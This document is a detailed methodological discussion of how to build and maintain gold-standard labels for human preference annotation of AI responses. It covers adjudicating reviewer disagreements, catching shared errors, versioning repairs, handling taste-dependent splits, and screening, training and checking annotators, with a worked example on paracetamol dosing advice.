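Discussion works well when one reviewer has noticed something the other missed. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) used it when scoring 4,134 AI responses for whether reassurance had crowded out the help a user had asked for. They first scored ten responses together to calibrate, then scored the rest independently on scales from 0 to 3 and wrote reasons for extreme scores. They discussed a response only if their scores differed by at least two points.

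That threshold saves time but can miss disagreements that affect the result. A response counted as a failure if its two scores for crowding out averaged 2 or more. When one author gave a 1 and the other a 2, they disagreed about whether the response had failed, but the gap was too small to trigger a discussion, and the response passed with an average of 1.5. Ariel and Laban found that the ranking of models did not depend on how they combined the scores, so the threshold did little harm to their comparison. It would do more harm in a gold set, where each label has to be right. The project refers every item on which the two reviewers' labels differ.

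A discussion can also end because one person gives way. A junior reviewer may defer to a senior one, or a tired reviewer to a stubborn one, and the final label looks the same as if the evidence had persuaded them. Even without pressure, reviewers who work together come to share assumptions. Ariel and Laban acknowledge that two authors who developed a scoring guide together are almost bound to agree, so they recruited two outside raters for 191 of the responses. For crowding out, the weighted kappa between the outsiders' average scores and their own was 0.82.

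Moll and colleagues referred disagreements between two oncologists to a senior haematologist. The oncologists agreed directly on 65.2% of the 500 questions. The researchers kept another 28.6% after adjudication and excluded the remaining 6.2%. The haematologist sorted the disagreements into five categories, and most were minor. In 39.2% of the adjudicated cases, the two answers were equivalent or interchangeable. Another 36.4% had no clinical significance, and only 8.4%, or 12 questions, were clinically significant.

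The project copies these categories because they call for different decisions. If two answers are equivalent, the gold label should accept both, because choosing a winner would create a false standard. A clinically significant disagreement requires another review of the evidence. Some items will remain contested after that review and need separate treatment.

Chu and colleagues assigned adjudication to an annotator who had not labeled any of the responses before and who followed the same stages in the same order as the original two. The adjudicator reviewed 823 of the 2,598 responses, or 31.7%. Many needed adjudication because the researchers compared details as well as verdicts. The original annotators disagreed about whether the reasoning as a whole was sound on only about 10% of responses, but they disagreed about the soundness of at least one step in 595 responses, or 22.9%. A developer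 with a small budget could limit the comparison of detailed reasons to the high-risk slices.

An adjudicator is faster than a committee and makes responsibility for the decision clear, but a mistake by the adjudicator becomes the gold label. Reviewers may also stop arguing once they know what the adjudicator usually thinks. To limit deference, the project's adjudicator labels the item before reading the two reviewers' records, which have no names or job titles. The adjudicator must then cite a guideline clause or evidence for the decision, and either reviewer can attach a dissent.

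### A disputed comparison from start to finish

For example, in one of the project's randomly drawn medical items, a user writes that he drank a cold and flu powder an hour ago, now has a headache, and wants to know whether he can take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets. Response A confidently tells him yes, says that the powder treats the cold and the tablets treat the pain, and adds the limit of eight tablets in 24 hours. Response B is more hesitant and tells him to check the packet first, because many of these powders contain paracetamol, and to wait until four hours after the powder if his does.

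In a pilot, two of the three ordinary annotators who judged the item chose A, so a majority vote would have made A the gold label.

The first reviewer, a pharmacist, chooses B. She cites product leaflets showing that a single sachet can contain 1,000 mg of paracetamol, as much as two tablets. If the user's powder is one of these, A's advice would double his dose and break the four-hour rule. The second reviewer, a doctor with 20 years' experience, chooses A. He points out that some powders contain no paracetamol, that the user never mentioned any, and that B does not answer the question directly.

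If the two had talked it over, the pharmacist might have given way to the more senior doctor. Instead, the adjudicator labels the item B and then reads both sets of reasons. She sees that the reviewers agree about the medicine but disagree about the guideline. Under version 1.2, unsafe medical advice always loses, but there is no rule for advice that is safe with some products and unsafe with others.

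Annotators would meet the same gap in other comparisons, so instead of just picking a winner, the adjudicator refers it to the person responsible for the guideline, who adds a rule in version 1.3: "Treat medical advice as unsafe if it could cause serious harm in a common situation that the user has not ruled out." Under the new rule, B is better. The doctor accepts this but worries that the rule will reward assistants for raising needless doubts, so the developer records the doctor's dissent.

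| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Medical item 41, first version |
| Sampling | Random draw from the medical slice, weight 18.75 |
| Gold label | B is better |
| Independent labels | Pharmacist: B. Doctor: A. Adjudicator, before reading their reasons: B |
| Evidence | Leaflets for cold and flu powders, some with 1,000 mg of paracetamol per sachet; minimum of four hours between doses |
| Rationale | A could double the user's dose, and he has not ruled out paracetamol in the powder |
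| Cause of the dispute | Missing rule in the guideline |
| Guideline version | 1.3 for the final label; 1.2 for the reviewers' first labels |
| Dissent | Doctor: the new rule may reward unnecessary warnings |
| Reasons to reopen | A change to the rule or to dosing advice |

The doctor's objection also suggests a minimal pair. If the user instead names a powder that contains only a decongestant, the danger is ruled out, and A is the better response because it answers him directly. An annotator who has learned to reward every warning will get this version wrong. The altered item is reviewed separately before it is added to the boundary cases.

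### Errors that nobody disputes

The procedure so far examines an item closely only when the reviewers disagree. Suppose each reviewer gets 10% of items wrong, and their mistakes are independent. On a choice between A and B, they will agree on 82% of items, and only about 1% of the agreed labels will be wrong. Now suppose that half of each reviewer's mistakes come from items that mislead both of them. They will agree on 91% of items, but about 6% of the agreed labels will be wrong, so the gold set will be worse even though the agreement rate is higher.

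Chu and colleagues caught a few errors of this kind with a logical check. They had already removed questions whose evidence did not support a single correct answer, so an answer had to be correct if every step of the response followed from the evidence, the reasoning addressed the question, and the final answer followed from the reasoning. The check flagged any response that annotators had judged to meet all three conditions but marked as incorrect. Four responses that both annotators had labeled identically went to the adjudicator for this reason alone. The other 1,775 responses on which they agreed entered the results without further review.

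Similar checks take little work, because a program can flag any item whose reviewers ticked "contains unsafe advice" for A and still labeled A as better. But a logical check can't find a mistake that is consistent across the whole record. If neither reviewer knows that flu powders can contain paracetamol, both will tick "safe" for A and choose it. The only way to find that mistake is to have someone else review items on which the first two agreed.

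Li and colleagues rechecked benchmark labels while comparing two AI judges: JEV, a commercial system that gives a verdict and probabilities but no explanation, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. From a subset of 990 benchmark items, they took all 163 on which at least one judge disagreed with the existing label, and added 20 control items on which both judges had matched it. One team member reviewed all 183 without knowing which were controls.

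The most revealing group was the 55 items that both judges had apparently got wrong:

| Benchmark | Items both judges "missed" | Original label confirmed | Final human label matched the judges | Undecided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HaluEval (is an answer supported by the evidence?) | 26 | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| JudgeBench (difficult response pairs) | 15 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| RewardBench (general response pairs) | 14 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

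On HaluEval, 23 of the judges' 24 apparent mistakes were errors in the benchmark, which had labeled answers as hallucinated although the supplied evidence supported them. Li and colleagues would have missed all of these errors if they had reviewed only the items on which the two judges disagreed with each other.

The final human label matched the original on 18 of the 20 control items and was undecided on the other two. No label was overturned, but 20 items are too few to show that the rest are correct. If 14% of the labels in a large collection were wrong, a random sample of 20 would still contain no wrong labels about 5% of the time.

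Li and colleagues had planned to use two human reviewers, but replaced the second with an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1. They used the model's labels only to identify items that needed another look, and one of the paper's authors decided the 39 items on which the model and the human differed. Nobody rechecked the items on which they agreed, so any error they shared would have gone uncorrected. The human and the model agreed on 92.9% of the HaluEval items but only 58% of the RewardBench items (kappa 0.29), so the HaluEval result is more convincing.

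The project sets aside part of its review time in every slice for items that reviewers agreed on. Suppose they agree on 75 of the 100 self-harm items. The developer draws 30 of the 75 at random and mixes them with disputed items, so that a new reviewer can't tell which are which. If she finds no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than five of the 75 labels are wrong. If she finds even one, the project reviews the other 45 as well. She should come from a different team or profession if possible, because a colleague with the same training may miss the same errors.

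### Suspect items and repairs

Annotators' answers to gold items provide more evidence about the labels. Suppose eight of ten annotators miss the same medical item, though each of the ten gets about 95% of the others right. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of that would be about one in 600 million. The misses must have a common cause, which could be a wrong gold label, an unclear guideline or a mistaken belief that the annotators share.

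The developer should send such an item back for review rather than change the label automatically. If Li and colleagues had trusted the two AI judges whenever both rejected a label, they would have been right on 24 of the 26 HaluEval items but on only one of the 15 from JudgeBench. In the project, ordinary annotators may well prefer the confident answer about the flu powder, and the gold label would still be right. The new reviewer should see neither the current label nor the annotators' answers.

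Moll and colleagues similarly found errors in their adjudicated reference answers. On one run, their AI system disagreed with the reference on 115 of the 469 questions they had kept. The senior haematologist classified 33 of these cases as clinically significant errors by the system. In 39 cases both answers were defensible, and in 11 the system was right and the reference was wrong, so more than two-fifths of the apparent failures were not clear mistakes by the system. Because the haematologist had also adjudicated the original disagreements, the researchers asked another oncologist to classify 46 cases independently. The kappa between the two was 0.67 across six categories.

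Reviewing only the items that annotators missed biases their scores upward, because correcting the labels on those items can only raise the scores. When annotators match a wrong label, the item counts as a success and nobody reviews it. The corrected HaluEval scores have this weakness, because both judges matched the existing label on 204 of the 240 answers in the subset, and the reviewer checked only six of those 204. The project therefore also reviews a random sample of items that annotators passed.

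The repair for a suspect item depends on the problem. If the reviewers misread a response, the developer corrects the label. If the guideline was unclear, its owner adds a rule, and reviewers recheck every gold item that the rule affects. If medical advice has changed since the first review, the label needs new evidence. If both answers prove defensible, both should count as correct. The developer should withdraw an item from scoring during the review, so that annotators don't lose work over a label that may be wrong.

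Each repair creates a new version of the gold set. The developer keeps the old version, numbers the new one, and logs what changed, why, and who approved it. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a rise in accuracy came from better annotation or from easier items.

Li and colleagues tested a system that accepts JEV's confident verdicts and sends the uncertain ones to GPT-6. An early version of their paper reported that the system kept 99.4% of GPT-6's accuracy at 56.8% of the cost on 510 pairs. In the current version, with 1,610 pairs, the same system is 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 and costs 41% as much. The results differ because the test set changed: JudgeBench, where JEV needs help most often, fell from 53% of the pairs to 17%. The researchers had kept the original pairs identifiable, so they could show that the result on those pairs was the same as before. The project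 can likewise compare two periods on the items that both versions of its gold set share.

After a correction, the developer has to rescore every result that used the old label. On the 240 HaluEval answers, the corrections changed 28 labels. JEV's accuracy rose from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%, which put GPT-6 ahead. In the project, annotators got 56 of the 80 random self-harm items right, or 70%. Suppose reviewers correct four of those gold labels, turning three misses into correct answers and one correct answer into a miss. The score becomes 58 out of 80, or 72.5%. Weighted accuracy for the whole project rises by only 0.025 percentage points, because each self-harm item represents 6.25 comparisons. A correction to one everyday item, which represents 190 comparisons, would shift it by 0.38 points.

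A change to the guideline needs different handling. An annotator who chose the confident answer about the flu powder under version 1.2 broke no written rule, so the developer should remove that item from her score. But her label is still wrong for training, because the developer now wants the assistant to treat such advice as unsafe. The developer therefore scores her answer under version 1.3 when estimating the accuracy of the 50,000 labels. The project also searches the 1,500 medical comparisons for other cases that the new rule affects and has annotators relabel them.

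## Handling comparisons that have no single right answer

On some comparisons, reviewers still choose different responses after adjudication, even though they have read the evidence and the guideline and understand each other's reasons. Gold labels are hardest to defend for these comparisons. If the developer records one answer as correct anyway, annotators with a legitimate minority view lose marks for it, and the rest learn to guess what the reviewers like.

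Suppose that 30 of the 100 gold items an annotator answers in the invented project depend on taste, and that the reviewers always preferred the shorter response. An annotator who always prefers the longer one, and gets 95% of the other 70 items right, scores about 67%. An equally careful annotator who shares the reviewers' taste, or has worked it out, scores about 97%. A developer who dismissed everyone below 80% would keep only the second. The finished labels would show more agreement than exists among users, and the reward model would learn to favor brevity as if all users preferred it. This is an argument about incentives, not an experimental result, but any annotator whose pay depends on hidden checks has a reason to work out the reviewers' taste and answer accordingly.

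Many comparisons don't depend on taste. A response may get a fact wrong or ignore an instruction, or a written safety rule can settle the case in advance. In the original paracetamol pair, an annotator who prefers the unsafe response for its warmth has made a mistake, however many people share her preference. Similarly, if a user asks for a cover letter of at most 200 words, response A might have 190 words while response B is better written but has 320. If the guideline ranks explicit limits above style, A is the correct choice, and anyone can check this by counting the words.

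A comparison between two equally good birthday poems, one rhymed and one in free verse, has no single right answer because no fact, instruction or rule favors either. A single gold label would test only whether the annotator shares the reviewers' taste in poems.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder case. A user asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says there are none, and the other lists some. The developer can write a rule against recommending physical punishment, and annotators can apply it consistently, but the rule won't change the minds of those who disagree with it. Because the developer has made the decision, the labels no longer measure what the public prefers.

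### What annotators disagree about

How strong the objection is depends on how many disagreements are about taste. Zhang and colleagues examined the individual judgments behind two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 comparisons. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of both responses in each of about 12,000 comparisons, and the researchers treated the response each annotator rated higher as the one that annotator preferred. They counted a comparison as divided if annotators favored different responses and at least one preference was strong. In MultiPref, 39% of comparisons were divided, as were 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons.

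The researchers studied 100 divided comparisons from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |
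| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Each column adds up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes. The shares are approximate. When three of the researchers classified 50 more comparisons from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58, so they often disagreed about the causes.

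Length was the most common cause of disagreement. For instance, annotators split between a 356-word and a 53-word answer about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. A developer who gave every such comparison a single gold label would penalize many annotators for their taste. But errors contributed to 14% of the divided comparisons in one dataset and 24% in the other. Some annotators may have missed the error, and others may have noticed it but thought it unimportant. A careful reviewer could settle at least some of these cases, so a split vote doesn't prove that both answers are acceptable.

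Standard reward models handled the divided comparisons badly. Zhang and colleagues trained several, using either the majority label or every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 unseen comparisons from each dataset. Ideally, a model would give two responses similar scores when people are split between them. But when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, one model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two an average of 1.34 points apart. That gap was much closer to the 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner than to the 0.86 when most of them saw a tie.

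The researchers also tested whether a small score gap could identify strongly divided comparisons. Given one divided comparison and one on which annotators agreed, the standard models rated the divided one as more divisive only 40% to 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Training on every annotator's label didn't help. A single score per response can't distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the annotators love and half dislike. The researchers' alternative gives each response an average score and a variance, which measures how widely opinions spread. It rated the divided comparison as more divisive 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and predicted annotators' choices about as accurately as the standard models did. It is still too unreliable to decide which gold items are contested.

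### People who disagree with themselves

A split vote can also come from people who have no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four diagnostics that check whether an annotator's answers stay consistent. The developer can show her the same item later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the responses, or use different items that raise the same value.

The researchers distinguish four kinds of response, each with its own remedy:

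- A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no real preference. The developer should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the annotator forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. The developer should improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously.
- A measurement artifact comes from a confusing task or careless reading. The developer should fix the task or screen the annotators.
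- A genuine preference belongs in the training data, even when other people disagree with it.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM, a dataset in which people rate AI responses on a 100-point scale. In each case, someone had rated the same exchange on different occasions and given scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later evasive. The researchers chose these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common each type is in ordinary annotation.

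Ghafouri and colleagues found that 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped when they removed inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. They identified inconsistent annotators by comparing how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much random selections of that person's ratings varied. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

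Annotators with good judgment may still give widely varied ratings within a theme. Prompts about privacy, for example, range from harmless to dangerous, and an annotator who tells them apart will have more varied ratings than one who calls them all harmful. The filter may therefore remove some discerning annotators along with more permissive ones. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, but using only the less consistent ones also changed it on 11. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

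*Diverging Preferences* and the work on inconsistency call for different remedies because a split vote can come from disagreement between annotators or from inconsistency within each one. Suppose ten people vote six to four for response A. If each has a settled preference, all ten will make the same choice next week, and the developer should preserve both views. But if each chooses A with a probability of 60% every time, they will repeat their own choices only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). In that case there is no minority view to protect, and the developer should ask a better question or give the answers less weight. A developer who sees only one round of votes can't tell these cases apart, and may preserve noise or discard real views.

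### When context or discussion helps

Annotators disagree about some comparisons only because the prompt leaves out a fact. In an example from *PairPref*, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter. The assistant should recommend the hand-poured coffee if he has enough credit on his wristband, and coffee from the self-serve urn if that is all he can afford. Annotators who don't know his balance could argue about whether to respect his taste, but the answer is fairly clear once the prompt includes it. Two annotators who checked 200 such pairs of situations agreed 99.25% of the time about whether the user's preference applied.

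*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested when to add context and when to have annotators discuss an item. Annotators rated the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments, and marked a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single number. On a ten-point scale, someone who marks 2 to 8 finds the item ambiguous. If one person marks 1 to 3 and another marks 7 to 9, both are fairly sure, but they disagree.

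The researchers added context to ambiguous items. They gave annotators an example sentence for each word in a word pair, and showed them the comment that each online comment replied to. For items with high disagreement, they had people discuss the ratings and write guidelines, which new annotators then used. Among the most ambiguous tenth of items, the added context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Among the tenth with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments.

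Each of these groups contained only five items, chosen for their extreme scores, so some improvement was likely on a second measurement anyway. Still, only the remedy aimed at each problem produced a statistically significant reduction in it. The new guidelines had no significant effect when Chen and Zhang applied them to every item. Some were too narrow to help elsewhere, and others were vague, such as the advice that condescending statements are likely to be toxic. When the researchers simulated applying each remedy only where it was needed, average ambiguity and disagreement fell, but not significantly.

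Discussion works best when there is a right answer to find. In *Cicero* (2018), several rounds of discussion raised workers' accuracy on a word-association task from 66.7% to 98.8%. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) compared a task of this kind with a more subjective one. In the first, crowdworkers used a written definition to decide whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a place. In the second, they decided whether a product review was sarcastic, with no written definition of sarcasm. Small groups with at least one dissenter discussed each case in two rounds. Each member then chose a final label privately and could also call the case irresolvable.

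On the task with a written definition, discussion made individual answers more accurate. Asking workers to reconsider alone did not, and neither did showing them that others disagreed. Some workers said the definition had settled the dispute. Groups were less likely to agree if their members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of agreement were about 88% lower when everyone in the group blamed taste than when nobody did. But the workers named these causes after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree.

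Agreement was also less likely to be correct when workers thought a case needed more expertise. In the project, a group of laypeople might therefore agree on the wrong drug dose. A pharmacist and a doctor can usefully discuss evidence about the dose, but discussion is unlikely to settle which of two safe answers is the better length.

### Five ways to label a 60–40 split

In one version of the paracetamol comparison, both responses correctly tell the user to wait. Response A does so in two lines, while B adds a full explanation. The developer asks ten qualified reviewers, and six prefer A and four prefer B. Each reviewer makes the same choice as before when they see the comparison again. The guideline has a rule that unsafe advice always loses, but no rule about length.

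The table shows what an annotator would score under each option, with a single majority label for comparison:

| Treatment | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses "tie" | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label: A | 1 | 0 | 0 | Only if the developer wants to make brevity a rule |
| Exclude the item | No score | No score | No score | Screening annotators; tests limited to clear cases |
| Label it a tie | 0 | 0 | 1 | Cases where reviewers see no meaningful difference |
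| Accept A, B or a tie | 1 | 1 | 1 | Training annotators; keeping the random sample complete |
| Store 60% A, 40% B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | Training and testing reward models; comparing groups |
| Split into a rule and a preference | 1 if she marks both as safe | 1 if she marks both as safe | 1 if she marks both as safe | Testing the safety rule while recording taste |

Excluding the item is the fairest option for ranking annotators, because no one gains or loses by it. It can also make tests of models fairer. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 most divisive prompts that their method found in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. On 21, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred the response that complied. A cautious model would lose points for a consistent policy that many people support. But, like a unanimity rule, exclusion limits the accuracy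 figure to clear comparisons. If the project's reviewers contested 16 of the 80 random medical items, the remaining items would represent only 1,200 of the 1,500 medical comparisons.

A tie is the wrong label here because all ten reviewers had a preference. Annotators who agreed with any reviewer would score zero, and only those who answered "tie", which no reviewer did, would get credit. Ties suit pairs whose two responses reviewers find equally good or equally bad, provided that annotators can choose "tie" and the guideline explains when to.

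Accepting several answers protects annotators with minority tastes. But if an item accepts A, B and a tie, nobody can fail it, so it can't help identify careless annotators and it inflates accuracy. Of the 80 random medical items described earlier, annotators got 68 right, or 85%. If 16 of those items accepted every answer, annotators got 52 of the other 64 right, or 81%. The developer should report both figures. A set of acceptable answers is more informative when the scale is finer. For this pair, the developer could accept "A slightly better", "equal" and "B slightly better", but reject "much better" in either direction if no reviewer felt that strongly.

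Storing the distribution of votes keeps the most information for training. With the formula that converts score gaps into probabilities, a 60% preference for A corresponds to a gap of 0.41. If the model learns from all ten votes, its average penalty is lowest at that gap, at 0.67, and rises to 0.93 if it gives A an 88% chance of being preferred. If it learns only from the majority label, the penalty falls from 0.51 to 0.13 as the predicted chance rises from 60% to 88%, so training keeps widening the gap. Storing the votes doesn't by itself solve the problem that Zhang and colleagues found, because a model with one score per response still can't distinguish a split from a weak preference that everyone shares.

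The developer can also use entropy to compare how divided items are, as Schaekermann and colleagues do. If p is the share of people who choose A, then:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the vote splits evenly. A 60–40 split scores 0.97, while a 90–10 split scores 0.47. In the study, sarcasm cases averaged 0.85, compared with 0.61 for cases with a written definition.

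A distribution is a poor standard for scoring individual annotators. Under the scoring in the table, an annotator who prefers B gets 0.4 for saying so and could get 0.6 by guessing the majority view instead, as predicted in the objection. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018) reduces this penalty by giving unclear items less weight when it measures an annotator's quality.

The distribution is more useful for checking a group. If 60% of annotators prefer A, the chance that 20 of them all choose it is about one in 27,000, so a unanimous vote could mean that they have learned the reviewers' taste. But ten reviewers give only a rough estimate of that share, which could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. At 88%, 20 annotators would all choose A about 8% of the time. The developer should look for the same pattern across several contested items before drawing a conclusion.

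Splitting the question works well for this pair because the guideline settles part of it. The annotator first marks whether each response gives unsafe advice, then says which one she prefers. The developer scores only the safety answers, so preferring the long explanation doesn't lower anyone's score. The extra question takes time, and it doesn't help with the two birthday poems, which no rule covers. The project therefore splits contested items only where a rule applies. For the others, it accepts every defensible answer, leaves the items out of individual scores, and keeps the reviewers' votes for training.

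The developer shouldn't treat a split over safety the same way. If four of ten specialists think an answer about mixing cleaning products is dangerous and six think it is safe, accepting either label could put dangerous advice into the training data. The project withdraws the comparison from scoring and training until new evidence or a written rule settles the disagreement.

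## Testing annotators with gold items

Most of the invented project's 600 gold items have settled answers. The developer scores individual annotators on these and leaves out the contested ones. It uses the settled items first to decide whom to hire, then to teach the guideline, and later to check the work as it comes in.

Each gold item can serve only one purpose, whether screening candidates, training annotators or checking their later work. Annotators learn the correct answers during training, so a later check with the same items would test their memory. Rejected candidates have seen the screening items and have little reason to keep them secret, so the developer can't rely on those items once work begins.

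The project therefore divides the gold set before any annotator sees it. All 490 random items become hidden checks, because the developer can estimate the accuracy of the 50,000 labels only from these items. Of the 110 boundary cases, 30 go to screening, 40 to training and 40 to hidden checks. Minimal pairs stay together, because an annotator who learned in training that the dental hygienist needs patients' names would have an advantage on the version for the cleaners. If one half of a pair came from the random sample, the other half becomes a hidden check too. Screening and training also need a few dozen clear comparisons, which reviewers can label quickly.

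### Screening before work

In 2022, OpenAI described how it screened annotators for InstructGPT. Its researchers flagged sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political content, in a set of prompts and responses, and ranked several responses to the same prompt. They then measured how often each candidate agreed with them on both tasks. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts and named the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognize sensitive speech. The researchers scored the written responses out of 7. OpenAI looked for 75% agreement on the sensitive-speech flags, 75% on the comparisons and a writing score of 6, but these were soft cutoffs, and the researchers made the final choices by judgment.

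A candidate as good as a researcher could miss a 75% cutoff on comparisons. When Stiennon and colleagues compared their own labels for summaries, they agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and agreement may be just as low on similar material. A soft cutoff allows for this disagreement, but screening by agreement with researchers' rankings still favors candidates who happen to share the researchers' tastes. The project reduces both problems by screening only on items with settled answers.

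OpenAI also had annotators put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A good score under one rule is weak evidence that an annotator can apply the other. If a project's guideline changes this much, the developer should retest its current annotators.

*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a Polish language-model project to which 70 people applied as annotators. Applicants rated responses from 1 to 5, corrected flawed ones, wrote a better answer where none was adequate, and briefly justified low ratings. The project selected annotators by how closely their ratings matched the gold standard, how clear their reasons were, and how aware they were of the subject. Written reasons are useful because a candidate who guesses between two responses is right half the time but will rarely guess the reason as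 well. In the invented project, candidates write a sentence on each boundary case, and reviewers compare it with the rationale on record.

Candidates are likely to be most careful when a job depends on the result, so a screening score shows how well they can judge with full attention, but not how well they will judge their thousandth comparison.

### Training with feedback

The annotators whom Kocoń and colleagues selected first rated and ranked 100 samples with gold labels. The project then gave each annotator a report on her errors and held group sessions about the guideline and its edge cases. Only annotators whose agreement with the experts met a set threshold went on to live work.

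Feedback can continue after the work begins. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, had online workers draw boxes around every face in a photograph. They tested five ways to improve the results, including bonuses, extra pay for crowded photographs and splitting the task into smaller steps. Only visible gold, which shows workers their accuracy after each gold item, helped. Testing workers both at the start and at regular intervals maintained quality better than doing either alone, and adding warnings and bonuses improved it further. The best version raised accuracy by 7.5% over work without visible gold.

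Drawing a box is a different skill from choosing between two responses, and a program can measure exactly how far a box is from its correct position. Feedback on preferences is more likely to teach annotators the reviewers' tastes, so the project gives feedback only where a fact, an instruction or a written rule determines the answer.

The choice of training items can also bias annotators. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on relevance judgments in which training worked best when the possible answers appeared equally often. If the shorter response won eight of every ten training items, annotators could reasonably conclude that the developer wanted short responses. The project balances its training items so that length, warmth and screen position do not predict the winner.

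An annotator who sees only "B is better" on the flu-powder item learns the answer to that item. If she also sees the rationale, that the user has not ruled out paracetamol in the powder, she can use the same reasoning on other questions about combining medicines. The project already has these rationales from adjudication, so it shows them to her with the relevant clause. It then tests her on new items, because repeating the old ones would mostly measure recall.

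Hettiachchi and colleagues also review evidence suggesting that training can save time as well as improve accuracy. Across four kinds of online task, including spam detection and image transcription, training improved performance by 5% and time by 40%. None of the four involved comparing AI responses, so the size of the benefit for preference annotation is uncertain.

### Choosing items for hidden checks

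*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* sets two requirements for the gold items a developer uses once annotation starts. They should have certain answers, because a choice between two equally good responses doesn't show whether the annotator thought about it or guessed. The paper's examples of unsuitable items include a pair of competent accounts of the history of the bed. Gold items should also look like ordinary comparisons, because an annotator who recognizes them can save her effort for them.

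Gold items need certain answers and should also represent ordinary work, but these requirements conflict because ordinary work includes many comparisons with no certain answer. A gold set that leaves out all of these comparisons is easier than the work itself. The more obvious its answers are, the less it shows about how annotators handle difficult comparisons.

The researchers' method for choosing items starts with a reward model. The model scores both responses in every unlabeled comparison and converts the gap into a probability, p, that people prefer response A. Its certainty is:

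certainty = 2 × |p − ½|

A score gap of 2 gives p = 88% and a certainty of 0.76, while a gap of 0.2 gives p = 55% and a certainty of 0.10. The developer ranks the comparisons by certainty, takes as many as it needs from the top, and has experts remove unsuitable ones. The items have the same format as the rest of the work because they come from the same pool.

To check the method, the researchers compared a reward model's choices with the existing labels in six preference datasets. In most of the datasets, the model matched the labels more than 90% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where it was most certain. GPT-4 produced the labels in one of the six, UltraFeedback, so agreement there is partly between two models. Even with a match rate just above 90%, nearly one in ten candidate answers could be wrong. If the model confidently preferred the unsafe paracetamol response, the algorithm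 would propose it as a correct answer, so the expert review is essential.

If the developer ranked all 50,000 comparisons together, the top of the list might consist almost entirely of everyday requests on which one response was plainly broken, so the developer should rank comparisons within each slice instead. Even then, the top-ranked items are not a random sample, so they can't replace the 490 random items for estimating overall accuracy. The algorithm is more useful for finding extra attention checks.

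### An experiment with disguised checks

The researchers tested such items with 90 people on Prolific, a platform that recruits participants for online studies. Each person chose the safer response in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were checks, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the checks were two comparisons the algorithm had selected. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added sentence telling them which response to pick.

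The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven comparisons:

| Type of check | Passed both checks | Missed at least one | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary-looking gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Items with an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who passed the ordinary-looking checks did better on the rest of the work than people who failed them, and this gap was wider than the one for the added instructions. The instructions tested whether people noticed them, which is slightly different from testing their judgment. The researchers chose at random which response an instruction would name, and in a comparison about using social media to hurt an ex-partner, the instruction was to pick the harmful response. Someone who judged both responses carefully but overlooked that instruction would have failed.

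The advantage of the ordinary-looking items is less certain than it appears in the table. Each person judged only seven comparisons, so one mistake changes their accuracy by 14 points. If a third of each group failed the checks, a 4-point difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. The seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, because the researchers kept only those on which a reward model gave the labeled winner more than a 90% chance of winning. The experiment therefore supports using clear items to find people who aren't paying attention to clear work, but it didn't test whether such items can identify people who will struggle with drug doses.

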